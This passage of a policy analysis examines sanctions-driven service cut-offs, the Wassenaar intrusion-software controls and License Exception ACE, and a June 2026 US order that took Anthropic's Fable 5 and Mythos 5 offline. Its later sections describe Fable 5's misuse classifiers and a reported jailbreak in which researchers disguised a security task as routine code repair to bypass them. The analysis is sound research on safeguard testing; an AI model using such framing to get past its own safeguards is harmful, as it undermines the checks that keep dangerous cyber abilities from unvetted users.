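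In a parallel dispute with SAP, the German maker of business software, the Delhi High Court ordered SAP India on September 21, 2026 to restore Nayara's software and support services immediately. It held that SAP's suspension was illegal and a breach of contract, as Jha (2026) reports in *EU sanctions cannot override contracts*. The ruling came fourteen months after the EU sanctions. Because of it, a provider that does business in both the EU and India risks a penalty in Europe if it serves Nayara and a lawsuit in India if it does not.

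### The prosecutor's email at the International Criminal Court

The dispute at the International Criminal Court concerned one official's account. In February 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14203, which authorized sanctions on people involved in the court's efforts to investigate or prosecute Americans and certain allies. Its annex named the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The order barred Americans from providing services to him or for his benefit, but it did not sanction the court itself.

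In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. European politicians took the report as a warning that the US government could use American suppliers to disable a public institution.

Microsoft gave a narrower account in June, saying that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Khan could still have lost his account while his colleagues kept theirs. The statement did not specify whether Microsoft or the court's administrators disconnected him, or how much notice he had. Microsoft told the New York Times that it had made the decision in consultation with the court, and that when the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges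 that June, their email accounts stayed on. The judges were under the same executive order as Khan, so Microsoft apparently had more discretion than Khan's disconnection suggested.

Khan solved the immediate problem by using another supplier, and the court later decided to change suppliers too. In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German public sector.

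### A ban with a date: Russia in 2024

Russian companies had more time to prepare for a much wider cut-off. On June 12, 2024, OFAC issued a determination under Executive Order 14071 that banned Americans from supplying anyone in Russia with information technology consulting and design services. It also banned technical support and cloud-based services for design and manufacturing software and for enterprise management software, which companies use for tasks such as accounting and supply planning. The ban took effect three months later, on September 12.

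OFAC exempted services to Russian subsidiaries that Americans owned or controlled, and services needed to wind down or sell a business in Russia that was not Russian-owned. BIS imposed a matching license requirement on many of the same kinds of software, starting September 16.

The drawback of giving three months' notice is that a Russian arms supplier, like any other company, has enough time to export its records and start moving to another system. OFAC evidently judged that denying Russian industry these services over the long run mattered more than surprise.

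### Why providers cut off more people than they must

Civil sanctions law imposes strict liability, so a company can owe a penalty for a forbidden transaction even if it did not know the transaction was forbidden. Under OFAC's enforcement guidelines, care and good faith can reduce the penalty but are not a complete defense. Criminal liability requires a willful violation. In 2025, the maximum civil penalty per violation under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

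Actual penalties are often far below the legal maximum. In April 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC about $3 million, less than 1 percent of the maximum of about $405 million, over 1,339 apparent violations, mostly involving blocked Russian entities or people in Crimea. OFAC gave Microsoft credit for reporting the violations itself and improving its controls. A company deciding whether to keep serving customers it may not be allowed to serve can hope for similar treatment, but its lawyers still have to tell it about the maximum.

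A provider that keeps a blocked user may owe a penalty, which is usually much more than it loses by cutting off a lawful one. Cutting off a lawful user usually loses it a subscription fee, or nothing if the account was free, and few individuals will sue over a design program. Nayara could sue because it was a large company with paid-up contracts and a court nearby. The ruling against SAP makes overcompliance more expensive for providers when the customer is a company like Nayara, but it does little to protect individual users, such as a student in Shiraz.

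Uncertainty about the rules adds to the loss of services. GitLab's *Trade Compliance* explains that the company still does not serve Syria because of export controls and "other practical considerations." GitHub, which sells similar products under the same law, concluded that it could restore nearly everything there. GitLab also supplies software that customers install themselves, which may account for some of the difference.

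Companies wary of violating sanctions can also turn customers away because of their ethnicity, not just their location. In 2012, an Apple employee refused to sell a laptop to a customer whom staff had overheard speaking Persian. According to EFF, the State Department then had to explain that no US law or policy prevented Apple from selling products to Iranian citizens or people of Iranian descent for use in the United States.

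### What the screening tools miss

A network address shows roughly where a connection comes from, so someone in Tehran who connects through a server in Frankfurt appears to be in Germany. The address also doesn't distinguish a German visiting Tehran from a resident of Iran. A company that collects addresses for another purpose may also have to use them to comply with sanctions. In 2020, the cryptocurrency firm BitGo agreed to pay OFAC about $99,000 after serving customers in sanctioned places. It had recorded their network addresses for login security but had not screened them for sanctions.

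GitHub combines network addresses with payment history. A payment card can reveal the country of the bank that issued it, but free users do not need one, and an emigrant may keep an old card for years. Payment data is also weak evidence of who is using a shared account.

Searching customer records for sanctioned names and places catches the obvious cases but can miss variant spellings and names in other scripts. When OFAC settled with Amazon in 2020, it described orders that went through because the address read "Krimea" instead of "Crimea." In Microsoft's case, the screening missed some blocked parties whose names appeared in Cyrillic or Chinese characters.

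Ownership tests are meant to stop a blocked organization from buying through a subsidiary. OFAC treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on a list. A supplier therefore has to find out who owns the customer's owners, and shareholdings can change after the sale. A threshold also misses influential owners whose stakes fall just below it. Rosneft's 49.13 percent stake in Nayara would not by itself have met a 50 percent test, but the European Union listed Nayara directly and so did not need to rely on one.

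Anthropic adopted an ownership test of its own in September 2025, though no sanctions order required it. The company already refused to serve China and some other countries, and it now also barred organizations anywhere that were more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic argued that such companies could face legal pressure to share data or cooperate with intelligence services at home, and that they could use its models to develop rival AI, including through distillation. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

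The rule closed a gap, since a Chinese company could previously have bought access through a subsidiary in Singapore. But it uses ownership instead of assessing risk. On its face, the rule covers Volvo Cars, a Swedish manufacturer mostly owned by China's Geely, whatever Volvo wants to do with the model. It doesn't cover an employee of a Chinese laboratory who opens a personal account through a server abroad, or a company that buys access from a reseller. An ownership threshold is easy to state and to defend to a customer, which may be why safety policies and sanctions both use one.

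Identity checks can settle some of these doubts. Adobe's *Request for information emails from Adobe Trade Operations* warns customers that Adobe may suspend their accounts if they do not reply within 14 days, and that they may lose their content as a result. An honest user who is in the hospital or overlooks the email could therefore lose files, and someone with a borrowed passport might pass the check. A genuine passport shows citizenship, but not where its holder lives, who owns their employer or what they plan to do.

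Of these tools, only an identity check can show a user's nationality with any confidence. Most sanctions on places do not require it, and GitHub expressly avoids using nationality to flag accounts. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to exclude foreign nationals, the location checks that providers had built for sanctions were of little use.

### How access came back

General licenses can help the most people, because every American company can rely on them without applying. In 2010, OFAC authorized free, publicly available tools for personal communication in Iran, such as email, chat and blogging. In 2014, it extended the permission to some paid services under General License D-1. It expanded the permission again in September 2022, during protests and internet blackouts, under General License D-2, which GitHub (2022) predicted would allow other platforms to offer their services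 in Iran.

A general license only works if companies trust their reading of it. EFF was still collecting cases of wrongful cut-offs in 2020, six years after D-1. GitHub spent two years obtaining its own license while D-1 was in force, presumably because a permission for personal communication did not clearly cover hosting private code for paying businesses. Users whom providers turn away may end up on less safe services. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) warns that Iranians had to rely largely on domestic tools that the state could monitor and censor.

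A specific license makes clear what one company may do. Adobe had one about three weeks after announcing its ban, while GitHub needed two years of talks. Neither license covered competitors, and a small provider without lawyers in Washington might never have applied for its own. A license also does not bind the other companies that a service depends on. GitHub warned its Iranian users that its payment processors might still refuse their payments.

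Wind-down periods give people time to prepare for losing a service, though they do not preserve access. OFAC included a wind-down license for certain dealings with the government in its Venezuela measures, and it delayed the start of the Russian ban. Sanctions often come without warning because, as Executive Order 13884 explains, a blocked owner could move money instantly. That reason applies much less to a designer's drawings or a programmer's own code. The three weeks Adobe gave its customers show that a provider and a government can end a service without making customers lose their files at the same time. GitHub may not have been able to offer the same period, since it was applying a different sanctions program.

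### From hosted files to hosted models

GitHub Copilot is a hosted AI service already subject to sanctions licensing. GitHub's license covers its cloud services in Iran, but its guidance still lists Iran among the places where it may not supply Copilot without authorization. A developer in Iran may therefore store code in a private GitHub repository but not necessarily use Copilot to write it.

Providers of hosted models have almost the same incentives to overcomply as cloud providers. Their customers also store conversations, documents and customized models with them. A wind-down period would let customers save their documents and conversations.

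Customers who lose access to a hosted AI model cannot take the model with them. Adobe's customers could open many of their downloaded files in another program, and Nayara could send email through Rediff. A company that has built a product around one AI model can switch to another, but the new model will answer the same instructions differently, so the company has to test the product again. For a hospital or a bank, retesting may take longer than the notice period in any of these episodes.

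GitHub's compromise is also difficult to copy. GitHub kept public repositories open because their contents were available to everyone anyway, and restricted only private and paid services. A closed model has no comparable public part. The nearest equivalent would be to keep offering a weaker model when the strongest one becomes unavailable, which helps only customers whose work the weaker model can do.

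Giving users notice before cutting them off is riskier when the service itself is dangerous. Unlike three more weeks of Photoshop, which harm nobody, three more weeks with a model that writes working cyberattacks could give a hostile user time to find more targets or collect enough answers to train a copy. A developer might therefore have good reason to cut off some users without warning, but much less reason to do the same to a customer who uses the model to summarize invoices.

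## The 2013 controls on intrusion software and security research

Security researchers break into software to find its flaws before criminals do, so they need much of the same knowledge and tools as criminals. In 2013, a group of governments agreed on an export control aimed at companies that sold hacking tools to repressive states. The wording also covered a good deal of ordinary security research, and the United States took more than eight years to put a version with exemptions into force.

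### What the Wassenaar entry controlled

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 41 at the time, that keeps common lists of arms and dual-use goods for its members to control. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) explains that members approve changes by consensus each December and then write them into their own laws. Russia is a member, but China and Israel are not.

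Kevin Wolf, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the 2013 controls were aimed at sellers of commercial hacking software, such as Italy's Hacking Team, Germany's Gamma (the maker of FinFisher) and France's Vupen (*Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, 2016). Governments had reportedly used products like these to spy on dissidents.

The members first defined "intrusion software" as software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path of execution so that the program runs instructions from outside. Many exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) fit this definition. The members excluded debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

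The 2013 controls covered products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and unpublished technology for developing it. They did not cover intrusion software itself. Wolf explained that if they had, anyone with an infected computer could have become an unwitting exporter by forwarding an infected email.

A researcher could therefore send an exploit abroad without a license but might need one to explain how to write it. McGuire (2016), who ran government affairs at the security company Symantec, objected in her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Cheri F. McGuire* that the explanation is often the most valuable part of a report because it helps the vendor find the root cause and avoid a superficial fix.

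### The 2015 proposal

On May 20, 2015, BIS proposed to require a license for these items to every country except Canada, with almost no license exceptions. According to the Federal Register notice, the entry included both proprietary research on vulnerabilities and penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks in search of weaknesses. BIS would look favorably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to some of their business partners. By default, it would deny licenses for anything that supported rootkits (software that hides deep in an operating system) or zero-day exploits (code that attacks flaws with no patch yet). McGuire replied that most of the flaws penetration testers find are zero-days, and that Symantec's own security products hook into the operating system much as rootkits do.

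Companies gave Congress detailed examples of how the controls would affect their work. *Written Testimony of Cristin Flynn Goodwin* (Goodwin, 2016), by a Microsoft lawyer, describes a kind of event that happened more than 1,000 times a year. In its example, a researcher in Switzerland sends Microsoft a tip about a flaw, with code that reproduces it. The American employee who receives the tip would probably need a license to discuss the details with the researcher, and another to consult a Polish colleague working in Britain. An application would take six to ten hours to prepare and about 30 days to get approved. Microsoft might then need more licenses to give its test code to the developers who would write the patch.

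Mulholland (2016), who oversaw product security at the software company VMware, described a real vulnerability report in his *Testimony for the Record*. The researcher was in Poland, his parent company was in the Netherlands, VMware's incident managers were in the United States and Canada, and its patch team was in India. Several of the engineers in the United States were foreign citizens. Mulholland counted four licenses for the border crossings and several more for the engineers. He may have overcounted, since EU law lets most dual-use items move between member states without a license, but the licenses needed for the American part of the process would still have delayed the patch.

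The rule would also have covered work done entirely within a company. VMware's engineers write exploits to test their own products, confirm that patches work and train colleagues. Engineers in several countries often develop these exploits together in real time. At Symantec, an American in the United States would have needed a license to discuss a new flaw in detail with a foreign co-worker, or with an American co-worker stationed abroad. Google (2015) asked to be allowed to share such information with its engineers wherever they were located.

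Symantec expected to need about 1,000 licenses at first, compared with fewer than a dozen applications a year before. Google estimated that it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google critical of proposed security tool export controls*. Both companies had an interest in a high number, and BIS said it expected to issue broad licenses, which would have lowered the count. But a broad license has to identify its parties in some way, and a company often doesn't know a researcher until that researcher reports a flaw.

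### How much of the harm came from the American draft

Van Diepen (2016), a State Department official, told Congress in his *Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen* that most other members had already applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy." VMware's evidence partly supports him, since more than half of the outside reports it received in 2015 came from people in Wassenaar countries, whom the control had evidently not stopped from reporting. EFF argued that the British version did not affect vulnerability reporting but that the American draft could be read to cover it. Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, likewise held in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that the control was never meant to restrict exploit research but that the draft did not clearly protect it.

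McGuire reported that Japan had written broad exemptions for security products and research, yet Hewlett-Packard stayed away from a hacking contest there in 2015. The company's head of threat research said it could not define and license the transfers in real time, as the contest required.

Meanwhile, the control barely hindered at least one of its intended targets. According to McGuire, Italy gave Hacking Team a blanket license to export worldwide, including to many of the countries the control was supposed to keep such tools from. A large vendor with one product and a friendly licensing office can handle a license requirement far more easily than a lone researcher can.

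### Withdrawal and renegotiation

BIS normally implements Wassenaar changes by issuing a final rule. Wolf said that BIS published the 2013 controls as a proposed rule instead because its staff began to fear during drafting that the technology control could harm American cyber defense. BIS received more than 260 comments, virtually all negative. Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the rule was overbroad and vague and would directly affect his research (Bratus, 2015).

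McGuire dates the withdrawal to July 2015, the month the comment period closed. In January 2016, Wolf said only that BIS would not finalize the proposal and had not decided what to do next. By then, 125 members of Congress had signed a letter asking the government to renegotiate or heavily revise the control. The next month, Abdollah reported in *US to rework arms control rule on exporting hacker tools* (2016) that the government was rewriting its proposal and that the White House supported making intrusion tools available abroad for legitimate security work.

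Symantec doubted that any rewriting could succeed. McGuire argued that attackers and defenders use effectively the same tools and differ only in intent, so no technical description can separate malicious use from defensive use. She thought a list of exceptions would soon go out of date, and preferred criminal law and sanctions against people who misuse the tools.

The United States went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017, and the members published three changes in December 2017, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). They narrowed the control on tools to cover only those specially designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, or for generating or delivering it. They excluded products that only provide basic software updates. They also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response."

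Vulnerability disclosure means identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both definitions depend on the recipient's job and the purpose of the exchange, and neither mentions nationality. This answered part of McGuire's objection, because the members had stopped trying to tell good tools from bad ones and instead described the protected activity.

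### Who can use License Exception ACE

The 2017 exemption covers only technology, so a defender who needs to send a controlled tool abroad relies on License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which BIS created in an interim rule on October 21, 2021. The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, and BIS revised it that May. The table follows the text of *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

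| Recipient | Can an exporter use ACE for intrusion tools? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under the strictest controls, such as Iran or North Korea | No |
| Government end users of countries on BIS's lists of concern, including China and Russia | No, apart from narrow exceptions for police, courts and national incident response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| Private organizations in China, Russia and other countries that raise national security concerns or are under a US arms embargo | Yes for subsidiaries of US companies, banks, insurers and medical institutions; for others, only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
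| Private organizations in most other countries | Yes |
| Governments that are not on the lists of concern | Yes |
| Foreign nationals inside the United States | Yes, unless they are nationals of a country in the first row or act for a government in the second |

Whichever row applies, an exporter cannot use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's permission. The rule therefore depends partly on the user's intent, as far as the exporter knows or has reason to know it.

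The carve-out for government end users is broad, covering public agencies, government-run research institutes and anyone acting on a government's behalf. It also covers utilities, airports and railways in which a government holds at least 25 percent of the voting shares, which is half of OFAC's ownership threshold. Public hospitals appear to fall outside it, because BIS excluded medical institutions from the definition.

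BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) apply the rule to particular cases. A researcher who privately sends an exploit to a foreign vendor needs no license, and the explanation sent with it is exempt if its purpose is to get the flaw fixed. System administrators, product developers and organizers of bug bounties (programs that pay outsiders for finding flaws) can count as people responsible for a fix. Two researchers who only discuss their findings with each other do not qualify for that exemption, although ACE would often cover them if both were private citizens of friendly countries.

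ACE covers an American who trains the security staff of a corporate partner in a country such as China, but the trainer needs a license if the partner invites even a few government officials. The exemption for technology has no such limit on governments. An American company could explain a flaw to a Chinese agency responsible for fixing it, if no other control applied, but would need a license to give the agency the testing tool.

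These rules remove most of the delays in the 2015 examples. Microsoft's employee could answer the Swiss researcher at once, and VMware could send the explanation and its test tools to its engineers in India. A Chinese engineer in VMware's California office could normally work on them too, but sharing the tools with an Iranian colleague without a green card might still require a license.

### How the exception has worked

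BIS received 12 comments on the 2021 rule, compared with almost 300 on the 2015 proposal. The drop is encouraging because the government had addressed the main objections, but companies may also have tired of the subject. The number of comments also doesn't show how License Exception ACE works in practice. Its text did not change between May 2022 and August 2026.

Companies do not have to file anything with BIS when they use ACE, so the exception is quick to use but hard to evaluate, because nobody outside the companies knows how often they use it. BIS predicted about 170 additional license applications a year, each taking roughly half an hour, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. At Microsoft's figure of six to ten hours each, the same applications would take 1,020 to 1,700 hours. Neither estimate includes the time companies spend deciding whether they need a license. One commenter called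 BIS's estimate far too low, but none of the commenters supplied data for a better one (Federal Register, 2022).

Lawyers disagreed with BIS about how useful ACE would be. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) predicted that it would help only a narrow subset of exports because it depended so heavily on the facts of each case. BIS estimated that exporters could use it for about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries and would need licenses for about 50. Both forecasts may be right in a sense, because a company that qualifies for the exception may still pay a lawyer to confirm that it does.

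Another company warned that checking for government ties would discourage cross-border work with researchers and bug bounty hunters. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement so that listed governments could not obtain tools through intermediaries. This is probably the part of the rule that still hinders defenders most, because a company may know a bug hunter only by an online handle, which makes them harder to look up than a bank.

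Much penetration-testing software contains encryption and falls under older encryption controls, which have their own license exception. An exporter could have avoided ACE's ban on unauthorized use by adding encryption to a hacking tool. In 2022, BIS closed this loophole by writing the same ban into the encryption exception.

### Applying the precedent to hosted models

The case shows that governments can protect defensive research by exempting an activity, even when attackers use the same tools. But the American exemption took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members agreed on the control in December 2013. American researchers suffered little harm in the meantime because BIS asked for comments first and then dropped its draft rule. If BIS had issued a final rule in 2015, they would have needed licenses while diplomats negotiated at a body that decides by consensus once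 a year. An is-informed letter takes effect at once, so researchers have no chance to object beforehand.

An exporter of a penetration-testing tool has to judge the recipient before sending the tool, because the recipient can keep it and later use it in an attack. The provider of a hosted AI model can keep monitoring its customers, so an exemption for defensive work would be easier to police for hosted models, as long as the provider can tell defensive requests from attacks.

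BIS states in the FAQs that running penetration-testing software for a foreign client from a server in the United States is not an export, which is consistent with its 2014 opinion on cloud software. A tester who works this way therefore needs neither ACE nor a license. BIS also states in the FAQs that the EAR do not control services.

The wording of the exemption would not transfer easily to AI testing either. In vulnerability disclosure, a researcher sends information to the company that can fix the flaw. An outside evaluator's report on an AI model jailbreak would resemble this, but the developer would first have to give the evaluator access to the model. That access would not resemble disclosure, because the evaluator is not responsible for fixing the model. A similar exception for AI testing would have to cover the access as well, including for government evaluators, whom ACE treats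 according to their country.

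## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed an order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. The order left no time for public comment, unlike the 2015 draft on intrusion software.

### One model, two releases

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to its launch announcement, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

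Mythos 5 runs without Fable 5's cyber classifiers. Anthropic had advertised it as having the strongest cyber abilities of any model in the world, and at launch only the vetted partners in Project Glasswing could use it, to find and repair flaws in important software. A complete bypass of Fable 5's classifiers would have given any subscriber much the same abilities without the vetting, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 was more serious than a jailbreak of most public models.

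Anthropic expected some jailbreaks and tried to limit their reach. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin," a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. Someone who gets a request from this band past the classifiers has beaten a safeguard but gained little or nothing dangerous. Harmful jailbreaks can be narrow, unlocking one dangerous ability, or universal, unlocking a class of them. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model. Users noticed, although the fallback to Opus 4.8 occurred in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

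Before the launch, participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this on launch day and said it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

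### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power and belongs to Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the leader of the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

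On Friday, June 12, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. The source said the caller cited a national security threat without describing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent part of the day arguing with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials but did not persuade them.

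Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to apply for an individual license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The 90-minute deadline was given in the telephone call, although some later accounts attribute it to the letter, which allowed no time for compliance. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

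The letter cited a danger but gave no evidence for it. A Reuters story published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. Lawyers soon questioned whether he had the authority to issue the order.

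Anthropic's technical staff traveled to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Herrera and Nolan report that the first round of talks ended on Tuesday with the controls still in place. Access later returned in stages.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Glasswing partners |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | No customers | No customers |
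| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 US institutions that Commerce approved, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| June 30 | No customers, though Commerce had withdrawn the license requirement | The approved US institutions |
| July 1 | The public worldwide, with a new classifier | The approved US institutions, while Anthropic discussed its other partners with the government |

The June 26 letter did not mention Fable 5, the version with safeguards, so for four more days no one could legally use it, although some users could use Mythos 5, the unrestricted version. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government trusted a short list of institutions more than it trusted Fable 5's classifiers.

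### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House and used to be its AI czar, gave the government's account on X on June 13. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass of the guardrails between Fable 5 and the cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." Sacks also accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety."

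Other officials supported him anonymously. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites Politico's report that some described the controls as a last resort after hours of requests. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said the company's response had damaged the government's trust.

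Anthropic maintained that the finding was minor. On June 12, it said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without any bypass, and it disagreed that such a finding justified recalling a model from hundreds of millions of people. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected.

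After two weeks of testing, Anthropic published more detail. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tried on that task, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the exploit code, so it made the report sound milder than it was.

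Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also read Amazon's report. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that she found the researchers had presented a security task as ordinary repair work, then needed manual work to turn the model's output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris called this everyday defensive use of AI, and many security professionals agreed in an open letter. She is an experienced judge of such reports, having worked at Microsoft and held two government advisory roles, but she reviewed this one at Anthropic's request.

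Anthropic tested whether the output was dangerous, and its comparison with weaker models is good evidence that it was not. The government also had to consider whether a safeguard that failed on an easy task would hold on a hard one. The Haiku 4.5 results are not evidence on that question, because Haiku has no Mythos-level abilities for a jailbreak to expose. Proof that Amazon's technique also worked on harder tasks would have supported Sacks's description of a cyber weapon, but neither he nor the Commerce Department published any.

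The claim that Amodei refused to fix the flaw also depends on the deadline. Anthropic later fixed the flaw by training a new classifier during two weeks of work with the government. Nobody could have trained and tested one in 90 minutes, so a demand to fix or withdraw the model within that time was in practice a demand to withdraw it. Anthropic could still have voluntarily paused Fable 5 that afternoon, which would have lost it some revenue but perhaps spared its customers the longer shutdown.

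Relations between Anthropic and the government were poor before anyone found the jailbreak. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models, and officials had objected to a South Korean company on Anthropic's list of Mythos partners. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had played any part in the order.

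In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global, he said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, does this kind of assessment. He also said the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday, so any evaluation of Amazon's finding must have been quick.

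### The report of Chinese access

On June 13, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a third explanation. A person familiar with the matter said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

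Nolan instead describes the same report as a suspicion that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would have exposed a weakness in the classifiers, whereas access to Mythos through a partner's account would have exposed one in Anthropic's vetting or the partner's security, which better classifiers on Fable 5 would not have fixed.

The suspicion is a weak explanation for the form of the order, though it may be correct and a government might have good reasons not to reveal its evidence. Anthropic already prohibited use from China, so a Chinese group with access had evaded that ban and would not have applied for a license under a new one. Switching the models off for everyone would have stopped the group, but the letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans.

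### Why Americans lost access too

The order let Anthropic keep serving people who were not foreign nationals, at least inside the United States. Anthropic said it shut everyone out because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Anthropic's existing location checks could not identify foreign nationals, because a French engineer in Boston might have an American internet connection, bank card and employer. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that Anthropic would have needed licenses covering all the foreign nationals who used the models. The order also covered the company's own foreign staff, some of whom it needed for the repair.

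Even a passport would not always have shown whether a user was allowed access. Albergotti describes the order as limiting access to US citizens. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as covering foreign persons, a term that leaves out permanent residents under the EAR. If Mayer Brown's reading is right, a Mexican citizen with a green card could have kept using Fable 5, but a passport check would have excluded her.

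Business customers made the problem harder. When a company builds a model into its own product, Anthropic can see the company's account but not the individual users. Greenberg Traurig warned that deemed exports could occur through internal tools, automated agents and any system that passes data to a controlled model. A Canadian nurse using a Texas hospital's scheduling software might have reached Fable 5 without knowing it. To exclude her, Anthropic would have had to ask the hospital, which might have had to ask its software supplier.

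The June 26 letter avoided much of this difficulty by exempting approved organizations and their foreign employees. Anthropic then only had to recognize an organization's account, which it could already do.

### An illustration: screening 300 million users

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. For illustration, we can assume that it had 300 million users, 240 million of them foreign persons, and that a nationality check was right 99 percent of the time for both groups.

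The check would wrongly admit 2.4 million foreign persons and wrongly exclude 600,000 people who were entitled to use the model. About one in 26 admitted users would be a foreign person. If each foreign person admitted sent one request, and BIS treated each request as a violation, the maximum civil penalty at $374,474 per violation would be about $900 billion, close to the $965 billion at which investors had recently valued the whole company.

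BIS would be very unlikely to demand the maximum penalty. Microsoft paid less than 1 percent of its maximum in the 2023 sanctions settlement, but 1 percent of $900 billion is still $9 billion. A check that was right 99.99 percent of the time would admit 24,000 foreign persons, which would lower the maximum to about $9 billion. Many of the people who could have used Fable 5 probably did not try it in its first three days, which would also reduce the number of errors. With 3 million users in the same proportions, the 99 percent check would admit 24,000 foreign persons.

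Anthropic could not have run such a check in ninety minutes, because it would have had to process about 55,000 users a second. If a human reviewer needed two minutes to compare an identity document with an account, the company would have needed almost 7 million reviewers. Most users would also not have seen the request for a document by then. Even over the nine hours between the telephone call and the shutdown, Anthropic would have had to check more than 9,000 users a second.

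In 90 minutes, a company can switch a model off, redirect its traffic to another model and publish a notice. It can also block connections from abroad, but that would have left foreign nationals in the United States with access. With a few weeks, Anthropic could have asked business customers to certify which of their staff were US persons and reopened the models to those customers first.

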